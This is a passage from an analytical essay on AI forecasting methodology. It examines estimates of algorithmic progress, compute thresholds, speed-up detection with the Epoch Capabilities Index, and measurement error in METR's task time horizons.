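Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give an exponent on data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Whitfill infers that the fit may overstate the rate of progress by a factor of nine, but calls that figure a first pass. I would not put much weight on it, because the experiments and the historical sample differ in many other ways, including scale. The simulation's exact percentages also depend on how much hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume, but the direction and mechanism of the error do not. This test is more informative than simulating from Ho and colleagues' own formula, which would have been an inverse crime and would have left out the problem.

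### Data that break the correlation

One remedy is to include models of many sizes from every period. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, regressed scores on a broad knowledge test against log compute, release period and developer for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, so compute varied widely within each period.

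They found that the compute needed for a given score fell 7.5-fold between the first period and the last, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Including a separate term for each developer removes only the part of Whitfill's problem that stays constant for each developer. Even after this adjustment, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

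The frontier result also depends on which models had data. The best model in their first period was Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, although OpenAI released GPT-4 during that period. Compute at the frontier in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold in under two years, while growth of 5-fold a year would give about 14-fold between the midpoints of the two periods. Starting from a model behind the true frontier probably makes compute look more important than it was.

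A stronger remedy is to run an experiment in which the tester chooses the compute budget, so it can't be correlated with the date. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models at fixed compute budgets, combining model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

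Used together, the newest data and recipe improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. The yearly figure's error range of 1.49 to 1.65 applies only to this experiment. Progress at the frontier may differ, because the largest runs used less than a millionth of the compute that went into Llama 3 405B, and some improvements help only large models.

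### Algorithms that need scale

In the two-cause world, better algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, the type they replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

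Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and Chinchilla's corrected balance between model size and data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. The other changes they examined contributed a combined factor of only 2.6.

So an efficiency gain measured over time may largely reflect growing compute. Suppose a developer keeps using one unchanged Transformer design and trains ever larger models. Its efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If compute stopped growing, the apparent progress would stop too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares two estimates for 2012 to 2023, one that counts all measured gains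 (about 2.7-fold a year) and one that counts only gains that don't depend on scale (about 1.1-fold a year).

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated across several orders of magnitude of compute. Their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, adds that the finding doesn't settle how fast algorithms will improve at a fixed level of compute. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than it looked, but today's much larger compute budgets may have made possible new kinds of improvement that nobody has explored yet.

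A tester can include scale-dependence by letting some innovations raise k instead of adding to b. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises this possibility but lacks the data to test it.

### If compute also drives the algorithms

Algorithmic progress may depend on compute in another way, because researchers need it for the experiments that produce better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases a forecast on this idea. In its model, a system's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, and new ideas may become harder to find as it rises. After some months of adjustment, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If experimental and training compute grow together, halving the growth rate of both halves the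 growth rate of log time horizon.

In the simulated world, this makes b fall in proportion to compute growth. After the slowdown, true growth is 0.275 instead of 0.42, and the forecaster who attributed all progress to compute is right. The two worlds produce identical data until compute growth changes, so the forecaster could not know which one to expect, even with perfect estimates of k and b from the earlier record.

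Suppose the forecaster already knows k, has the same 24 quarterly scores, and continues to receive one score a quarter. A test at the 5% level would need about two and a half years of slower compute growth to distinguish 0.42 from 0.275 in 80% of simulated histories.

Whitfill and colleagues checked their theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Log time horizon rose roughly linearly with log compute, and one slope fitted both families fairly well. This supports the constant effect of compute that their forecast relies on, but it can't support the link from compute to algorithms, because the algorithms within each family are the same. They acknowledge that other theories with a constant effect of compute would pass the test equally well.

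They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. They also found some signs that compute has a weaker effect at larger scales. If it does, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

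Adding human researchers as an input changes the result only slightly. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of log time horizon by about 45%. A larger objection is that the model rules out the possibility that AI systems could do enough of the research to speed up progress without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback. Its rough calibration suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration without growth in other inputs, though it is getting stronger. The paper lists the rate of algorithmic progress inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns.

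A real slowdown in compute growth would be the best evidence, and there may have been a partial one. Writing in early 2026, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That is evidence against a world where only training compute matters. It is weaker evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' model, which also counts compute for experiments. They estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so total research compute could have kept growing while the largest training runs did not.

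### Current estimates

Whitfill and colleagues also derived an efficiency gain from time horizons, using the same calculation as in the two-cause world. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell for open models, then removed the part of that decline due to cheaper hardware. An estimate at the high end comes from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of capability.

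| Source | Evidence | Yearly efficiency gain | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training experiments | 1.57× | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Ho and colleagues | Losses of about 231 models | 2.7× | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | About 3× | Not given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5× | 1.9 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1 to 50 |
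| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, early 2026 | 10× | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Least compute per capability level | 60× | Not given |

These figures are not fully independent. Whitfill and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 to estimate the effect of compute, and Ho's judgement draws on several of the other studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes its range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study, and that range matches Ho and colleagues' interval.

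These studies also measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how little compute developers need to match an existing capability. They can do this partly by training a small model on a larger model's outputs, without counting the compute that went into the larger one. Catching up this way does not improve the best models at the same rate. Prices reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it. A slowdown forecast depends on how fast the best models would improve if compute for both training and experiments stopped growing, which none of these studies measures directly.

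### Thresholds that nobody has crossed

Compute-based forecasts such as Cotra's Biological Anchors report also require an estimate of how much training compute would make transformative AI possible. Cotra based this estimate on comparisons with biology. The lowest anchor, about 10^24 operations, is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The highest, about 10^41, is the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Cotra spread the probability over these two and several anchors in between.

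The split affects such a forecast even if compute growth never slows. A compute threshold falls as algorithms improve, so progress towards it depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain so far. In the two-cause world, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(s/k) a year. With k at 0.168, it grows 26-fold a year and reaches a threshold 100 million times the present level in 5.6 years. With k at 0.20, it grows 16-fold a year and takes 6.7 years, and with k at 0.12, it grows 98-fold a year and takes 4.0 years. All three worlds have the same capability trend. Cotra's original median was around 2050, and Ho reports the writer Scott Alexander's argument that underestimating algorithmic progress may have made it more than a decade too late.

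The threshold is harder to estimate than the split. Suppose two simulated worlds are identical except that transformative AI arrives at an effective compute of 10^30 in the first and 10^35 in the second. At a cutoff date when effective compute is 10^27, their histories have the same compute figures and benchmark scores, but transformative AI is 2.1 years away in the first world and 5.6 years away in the second. The threshold cannot be identified from the history before the cutoff, even with less noise and more models.

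The data can only rule out thresholds that developers have already passed. Llama 3 405B used almost 40 times the lowest anchor of 10^24 operations and did not transform the economy, so that amount was not enough with the methods of 2024. If a forecaster starts with equal probability on each of the 17 orders of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^41, reaching 10^27 without success removes the lowest three. The remaining probability is still spread evenly over the other 14, so whether 10^30 is more likely than 10^35 depends only on the prior.

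The result of a recovery test for this kind of forecast depends on how the tester draws the hidden thresholds. If they come from the forecaster's own distribution, and the rest of the model is right, the forecast ranges will automatically have the correct coverage. If they come from a different distribution, coverage can fall to zero without any warning in the visible data. So the test can find errors in the code and in the compute projection, but it can't show whether the threshold distribution is reasonable.

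Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* replaces the biological comparisons with an upper bound derived from scaling laws. To turn the bound into a central estimate, it multiplies each requirement's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, so a bound of 10^35 becomes about 10^32. In the simulated world, this adjustment brings the arrival forward by two years, and no observation so far could show whether five sevenths is the right fraction.

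Defenders of threshold models can reply that transformative AI won't appear without warning. Systems will probably automate some kinds of work before they can automate most of it, and the compute needed for that early automation may help forecasters estimate the final threshold. Suppose simulated systems can do half of all office tasks at an effective compute of 10^28, and the forecaster knows the remaining tasks need 100 to 10,000 times more. The threshold must then lie between 10^30 and 10^32, a far narrower range than the biological anchors give.

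I think this reply is correct in principle, but the narrower range comes from knowing the gap between the partial ability and the full one. If the gap could be anything from one order of magnitude to ten, arrival could still be 0.7 to 7 years away when the milestone is reached. Forecasters can measure the gaps between earlier milestones and assume that the last gap is similar. This is a more modest assumption than equating a training run with evolution, but it fails if the last abilities depend on a sharp break of the kind Caballero and colleagues could not predict from smaller runs. A tester can measure how much the milestones help by simulating some worlds with regular gaps, some with random gaps and some with a sharp break just before the threshold.

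## Detecting a speed-up with simulated benchmark scores

If AI systems begin to do much of the research that improves them, progress could speed up sharply, and forecasters would want to notice within months. A single benchmark is a poor guide because weak models all score near 0%, strong ones all score near 100%, and the best models often go from one to the other within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many benchmarks into one long series, then uses simulated scores to test whether the series would reveal a speed-up. Epoch AI maintains a public version of the series, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

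### From scores to capability

Both versions rest on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 95% when it is three units above.

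This closely resembles an item response model, which places test-takers' ability and the difficulty of test questions on one scale. The main difference is that the paper uses each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions. The fit uses 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

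Different parameter values in the equation can produce the same scores. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the scores unchanged, because only the difference between C and D matters. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves them unchanged. The paper fixes the zero point and the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

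The choice of zero point and unit can't create or hide a speed-up. Moving the zero point doesn't change any slope, and changing the unit multiplies every slope by the same factor, so the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one stays the same.

The assumed S-shape matters more. If every benchmark could have its own arbitrary rising curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Stretching the top of the scale would then fit just as well and would make steady progress look like a speed-up. The only other shape tested in the paper, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve), so the data don't show which shape is right. The paper doesn't report how large the speed-up looks with the straight line.

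### The simulated test

The paper's appendix gives example settings for the synthetic histories. With those settings, the test runs as follows:

1. Draw 600 models with release dates scattered over ten years. Capability rises by 0.35 units a year until a break, such as the start of 2027, and then rises several times faster. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 separates each model from the trend.
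2. Create 30 benchmarks whose difficulty keeps rising at the original pace.
3. Score each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discard scores below 5% or above 95%.
4. Estimate the capabilities from the remaining scores alone, and select the models at the frontier.
5. Fit a line with one break to those models, estimating the date of the break as well as the two slopes. Report a speed-up if the second slope exceeds the first by more than a set ratio.

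With baseline noise and every model speeding up, the procedure detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection 4.1 times slower on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up had little effect on detection time.

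The paper then simulated histories with no speed-up. The procedure reported a speed-up in 38% of them on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

The exact settings behind these figures are unclear. The main text describes speed-ups of 2, 4 and 8 times, affecting either a quarter of models or all of them. The appendix lists speed-ups of 2.5 and 5 times, affecting either a tenth of models or all of them. According to the appendix, the trend is based on the measured 0.55 units a year, but its example settings give 0.35, and its formula adds noise to capability only before the break. A footnote refers to a detailed analysis of false alarms in the same appendix, but there isn't one. These discrepancies are probably left over from earlier drafts. The code is public, so another researcher could rerun the test and report the settings along with the results.

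### What an alarm is worth

An alarm changes the odds of a real speed-up by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so with a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm can multiply the odds of a speed-up by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. A forecaster who gave a speed-up a 10% chance before the alarm should give it no more than 23% afterwards. The maximum multiplier is 1.9 in the noisiest or least favourable settings and 7 in the best.

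The paper calls detection reliable but doesn't give the detection rate, which also affects how much the absence of an alarm lowers the odds of a speed-up. If the procedure catches 95% of speed-ups, the absence of an alarm divides those odds by about 12, compared with only 3 if it catches 80%. A monitoring tool with many false alarms can still be good at ruling out a speed-up, but only if it rarely misses one.

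*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the detection method ad hoc and says that alarms should prompt further investigation, not be treated as definitive. Epoch AI's short public summary reports that the simulations "reliably detect a two-fold speedup within two to three months" and suggests that the index could give early warning. The summary doesn't mention false alarms, so someone who read only that would think an alarm is much stronger evidence than it is.

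The paper doesn't state what ratio triggers an alarm in its simulations, but for real data it uses 2. If the simulations also used 2, a true doubling would lie exactly on the threshold, and even a very precise estimate would fall below it about half the time. A better procedure would start with histories that have no speed-up, choose the threshold that gives false alarms in 5% of them, and then measure how long it takes to detect a speed-up.

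### How fast detection could be

A small calculation shows what is possible under the paper's example settings. Suppose the forecaster already knows the old trend and the date when the speed-up would begin, and observes every model's capability with noise s. If r models come out each year, the standard error of the extra pace after T years is

s × √(3 / (rT³)).

With 60 models a year, noise of 0.05 and a doubling in the rate of progress from 0.35 to 0.70 units a year, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change in 80% of histories after 2.2 months. Detection in two to three months is therefore possible in principle, but this calculation assumes the forecaster knows things that the real procedure has to estimate, such as the date of the change. A program that can place the change at any date will often place it just before a run of models that scored well by chance, much as specification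 searches in econometrics found variables that did not matter.

The formula also predicts that the detection time is proportional to (s/δ)^(2/3) / r^(1/3), where δ is the extra pace.

| Change in settings | Prediction from the formula | Simulations in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rises eightfold | 4.0 times slower | 4.1 times slower |
| All models speed up, not a quarter | 37% faster | 27% faster |
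| Pace rises 4 times, not 2 | 52% faster | Slightly faster |
| Pace rises 8 times, not 2 | 73% faster | Little difference |

The first two rows agree well, considering how much the formula leaves out, but the last two do not. A change that adds seven times as much extra pace should be far easier to detect, and the paper calls the result surprising. Saturation may be part of the reason. At eight times the old pace, models gain 2.8 units in a year while benchmarks become only 0.35 units harder, so many scores pass 95% and drop out. Some of the alarms may also have had little to do with the speed-up. Comparing the estimated break dates with the true ones would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

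### Speed-ups the simulation leaves out

The simulated histories follow a straight line with one break, which is also the shape the detector fits. The scores come from the same S-curve that the procedure uses to estimate capability. Generating test data with the same model used to analyze them is called an inverse crime, and it means the results are probably a best case.

The simulated scores also have too little noise. According to the appendix, the simulation adds noise to capabilities and difficulties but not to individual scores. In the fit to real data, scores typically differ from the curve by about ten percentage points, which corresponds to 0.4 units of capability on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Averaging over the roughly seven benchmarks a typical model has been tested on would reduce this error to about 0.15 units, three times the baseline noise. The formula above would then give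 four to six months instead of two to three. Steeper benchmarks would reduce the error, and errors shared between benchmarks would increase it.

#### Gradual changes and sudden jumps

Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary that a real speed-up might be more continuous than the simulated one. If the pace climbed steadily and took a year to double, the forecaster in the calculation above, who knows the old trend and the starting date, would need more than six months to detect the change instead of 2.2. By then progress would be about 50% faster than before. If the climb took two years, detection would take more than eight months.

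Conversely, the procedure can mistake a one-off jump for a lasting speed-up, because it can only represent a jump as a change of slope. If a new technique improves every later model by the same amount and the pace then returns to normal, the fitted line will look steeper for some time after the jump. None of the simulated histories contains such a jump, so the 38% doesn't include this kind of false alarm.

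#### Following only the record-setters

The procedure mainly uses frontier models, and a model can set a record partly because luck raised its score. The higher scorer of 2 equally capable models will on average score 0.56 standard deviations of measurement error too high, and the highest scorer of 20 will score 1.87 too high. This bias doesn't affect the slope if the number of competing models stays constant, but if the number grows, the bias grows with it and looks like faster progress.

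In September 2026, Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two latest models to set a record were about six points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If those errors were independent, going from 2 to 20 comparable models within a year would add about 2.4 points to that year's measured growth, on top of a trend of 14 points a year. Improving measurement has the reverse effect, because luck inflates record scores less over time, which makes progress look slower. The simulation can't show either bias because it keeps the release rate and noise constant.

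Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways to check whether the choice of data points affected its conclusions. It used, in turn, record-setting models, the main numbered releases from three large developers, the best score available on each day, and daily values interpolated between records. The interpolation keeps frequent releases from looking like fast progress. The main conclusions held in all four cases. The result for the numbered releases is the most reassuring, since a model's inclusion there does not depend on its score.

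#### Selective reporting

The simulation assigns benchmarks to models at random, whereas real developers choose which results to publish and may train with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI says that developers' reports may be cherry-picked. It reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for selective reporting by comparing capabilities estimated from benchmarks that major developers report with those estimated from benchmarks they don't. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the difference is not statistically significant. Because the comparison included only 19 benchmarks, this result is weak evidence that selective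 reporting is absent.

A constant inflation of 0.12 units would not affect the detection of a speed-up. If the inflation appeared over a single year, it would raise a true pace of 0.35 to an apparent 0.47, an increase of a third. That is less than a doubling, but it would make it easier for noise to push the estimate over the threshold. A tester could include this effect by having simulated developers run a dozen benchmarks and publish the best four, with the practice becoming more common over time.

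#### More than one kind of ability

A single score can't show that a model is stronger in mathematics than elsewhere. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower on the general index (164) but higher on the software version (167).

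In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether a single number can summarize a model's capability, using a leaderboard snapshot of 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. One factor dominated, and it was the only one retained under standard criteria. But on the 96 configurations with complete scores, three factors predicted results on a withheld benchmark better than one did. The advantage was modest, and it reversed when Zhu used tree-based prediction methods. A single scale therefore seems to be a reasonable summary that loses some information.

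That lost information could hide a speed-up or create the appearance of one. Suppose the index gives equal weight to two skills that improve at the same rate, and the rate then doubles for one of them. The index speeds up by a factor of only 1.5, which a threshold of 2 would miss. Now suppose one skill has always improved faster and evaluators gradually add more benchmarks for it. The index accelerates although neither skill has. Testers can simulate both cases by giving each model two capabilities and letting the mix of benchmarks change.

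This distinction matters because the measures that show a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Epoch AI found no acceleration in a fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, but that measure had just a year of data from before reasoning models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks, although they were the top two on the index.

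### The 2024 break

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied its procedure to real scores and found that the pace rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio was 1.95, just below the arbitrary threshold of 2, so the increase did not formally count as a speed-up.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the public index with 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Refitting resampled versions of the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the new pace to the old, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. A speed-up looks likely, but the data are consistent with anything from an increase of about a third to a tripling.

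The broken line left about 42% less unexplained variation than a straight line. Using a standard approximation, Epoch AI calculated that this multiplies the odds of a break by 5.7. An alarm in the simulations multiplies the odds, on average, by at most about half that. The 5.7 is probably too high, because the approximation counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, while the program tried 5,000 dates and kept the best.

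Epoch AI also found that the broken line did better by the same criterion in about 80% of resampled data sets, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. But every resampled data set comes from the same real record, so resampling can't measure how often a steady trend would produce an equally convincing break. To measure that, a tester would simulate steady histories with 17 record-setters, run the identical search on each, and count how many produce an apparent break at least as strong as the one in the real data.

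The estimated break also comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, even though the usual explanation for the speed-up is the arrival of these models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A jump in scores could explain the early date, because a continuous line with one break can't jump and has to start climbing faster beforehand to reach the later scores. When Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning line started nearly five points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

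Progress may instead have followed a smooth curve, which Epoch AI did not test in this analysis. Fitting a broken line to a path that bends steadily upwards puts the break near the middle of the record, and April 2024 is close to the middle of the paper's main data, which run from 2023 to late 2025. But when the paper added earlier models, the break stayed in mid-2024, with a ratio of about 1.7. That favours a real change in 2024, though the early data are sparse. When Epoch AI later compared candidate curves, separate lines for the two kinds of model fitted best overall, and several smooth curves did nearly as well.

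### Forecasts from the index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes one backtest, in which a straight line fitted to the frontier at the start of September 2024 predicts too little progress over the following year. The date was chosen as the worst case, just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

The paper describes the shortfall as slight, but a rough check suggests it may have been larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024. Continuing at the pre-break pace of 0.352 units a year gives 2.21 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. The difference is about ten months of progress at the average pace of 0.55 units a year. The paper's own line may have been steeper, since it used all the data up to September. Either way, the backtest was a single forecast at a date picked for its difficulty, so it can't show how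 accurate the method usually is.

The new trend held well for almost two years. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. The 13 record-setting reasoning models typically lay within about 1.2 points of the trend line. But no model had set a record since Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, so by September the best score was 2.7 points below the trend and near the bottom of the 90% prediction band.

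In November the record rose above the earlier trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Extending the earlier trend to that week gives about 168, with a 90% band from 164.5 to 174. The new score was therefore about five months ahead of the trend and at the upper edge of the band.

One point at the edge of a 90% band is not strong evidence of a speed-up. A steady trend would put a given new record above the band about 5% of the time, and several strong models came out that autumn. The scale had also moved, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can change the scores of older models. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it 166 in October. If refitting also added about two points to Fable 5.2's score, subtracting them would leave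 it four points above the September trend and well inside the band. Fable 5.2 should be compared with a trend refitted to the same version of the index.

Later records will help separate the explanations. If 174 was mostly luck, the old trend implies a frontier of about 175 in May 2027. If it was a lasting jump with no change of pace, the frontier should be near 181. If the pace has doubled since November, the frontier should be near 188. These values are far enough apart that forecasters can distinguish them with two or three new records, if they compare all the scores on one version of the index.

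## Measurement error in task time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit. METR's time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work, which are easier to interpret, but errors in measuring those hours carry over into the estimated time horizon.

### From passes and failures to hours

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a few seconds to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and records the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks have no valid human times and that METR uses an expert's estimate for those. An AI agent attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

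For each AI, METR fits a curve to these results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)).

Here p is the chance of success on a task with human time t, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the capabilities index uses. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

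METR sets each task's difficulty to the logarithm of the human time, instead of estimating it from the AI results as an item response model would. This puts h in hours and lets METR fit each AI separately. The fit treats the recorded times as exact.

The program picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n. To compute a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve each time. The intervals are wide. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for errors in the task times or the wrong shape of curve.

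### Better results, lower score

In a note of 20 March 2026, METR changed every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. A few extra successes on very short tasks should not change the model's 50% horizon, because it solves about half of tasks that take many hours. But the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, and the estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

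This happens because the fit penalizes failures more heavily when the predicted chance of success is higher. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, while one on a task with a 90% chance lowers it by only 2.3. AI systems do occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the large penalties for those failures push the fitted β down, which makes the whole curve shallower.

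For a strong AI, a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. The horizons METR reports imply that the original and altered curves cross at a task length of 5 to 6 hours, where both give a success rate of about 60%. The steeper curve then falls to 50% at 9 hours and the shallower one at 12 hours. Longer tasks would show which curve is right, but the suite has none over 30 hours. Only Opus 4.6, the AI closest to the edge of the suite, had a substantial drop in this test.

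This is misspecification, because the logistic curve leaves almost no room for careless failures on easy tasks. METR tried about ten other methods, including one that caps the success rate at 99.5%. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AIs best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

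### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program had a mistake that also made the curves too shallow. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood, it maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β².

Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and often use it to avoid fitting noise. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, which METR says had no good justification. The penalty lowered the 50% horizons of weak AIs and raised those of strong ones. Removing it cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

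A simple recovery test would have exposed the mistake. The tester would take the real list of task times, choose an h and a β, simulate passes and failures from METR's formula, and fit them with METR's program. Over many repetitions, the average fitted β would have been below the true one. Simulating from the fitted formula is an inverse crime, but it does no harm here because the fault was in the fitting, not the formula. Some of the simulated AIs would need horizons near the end of the suite, because with only mid-range AIs the error in h would have been small and easy to dismiss.

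The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used a different safeguard. METR perturbed its data and settings 10,000 times for each source of error and recorded how far the projected date of a one-month horizon moved. One set of perturbations varied the strength of the penalty between 0.01 and 0.2, but never set it to zero. This kind of test can show that a choice makes little difference within the range tried, but it can't show that every value in the range gives a biased result, because there is no true answer to compare the results with.

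### Adding noise to remove it

METR estimated how noisy the human times are by comparing different people's successful attempts at the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with measured times. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true time, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of 4.

Noise of this size distorts the horizon in two ways. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter, on average, than recorded, because overestimated times are more likely to be among the longest. An AI that solves these tasks therefore gets too much credit. Noise also flattens the fitted curve, just as noise in tree rings flattens the fitted relationship between rings and temperature.

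METR can't remove the noise, but it can add more and see what happens. The technique is called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, and works as follows:

1. Estimate the noise already in the data. METR used a standard deviation of 0.78/√n in the natural logarithm of the time for a task with n successful human attempts, and 1.05 for a task with only an expert's estimate. It treated the shortest tasks, which it had timed separately, as free of noise.
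2. Multiply the recorded times by random factors whose variance is λ times the existing variance. At λ = 1, the added noise is as large as the original. METR made 200 simulated data sets at each level of λ.
3. Estimate the time horizon in each data set and divide it by the original estimate.
4. Fit the curve e^(bλ) to these ratios.
5. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where the total noise would be zero. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by e^(−b).

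For Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Based on several methods, METR suggests a reduction of about 30% for frontier models but can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. The 80% horizon should perhaps rise by about 20%. For models before Opus 4.5, noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

The range is wide because the results varied across the simulated data sets. At λ = 1, the middle 95% of results ranged from no change in the horizon to a 150% increase. Dividing the horizon by the corresponding factors, 1 and 2.5, instead of multiplying gives reductions of 0% and 60%.

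The extrapolation adds a further problem, since every simulated data set has more noise than the real one. A 36% reduction at λ = −1 means that the fitted curve rises to 1.56 at λ = 1. A straight line through the curve's values at λ = 0 and λ = 1 stays within about 0.03 of the curve between them, but it gives a 56% reduction at λ = −1. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about which shape to use there.

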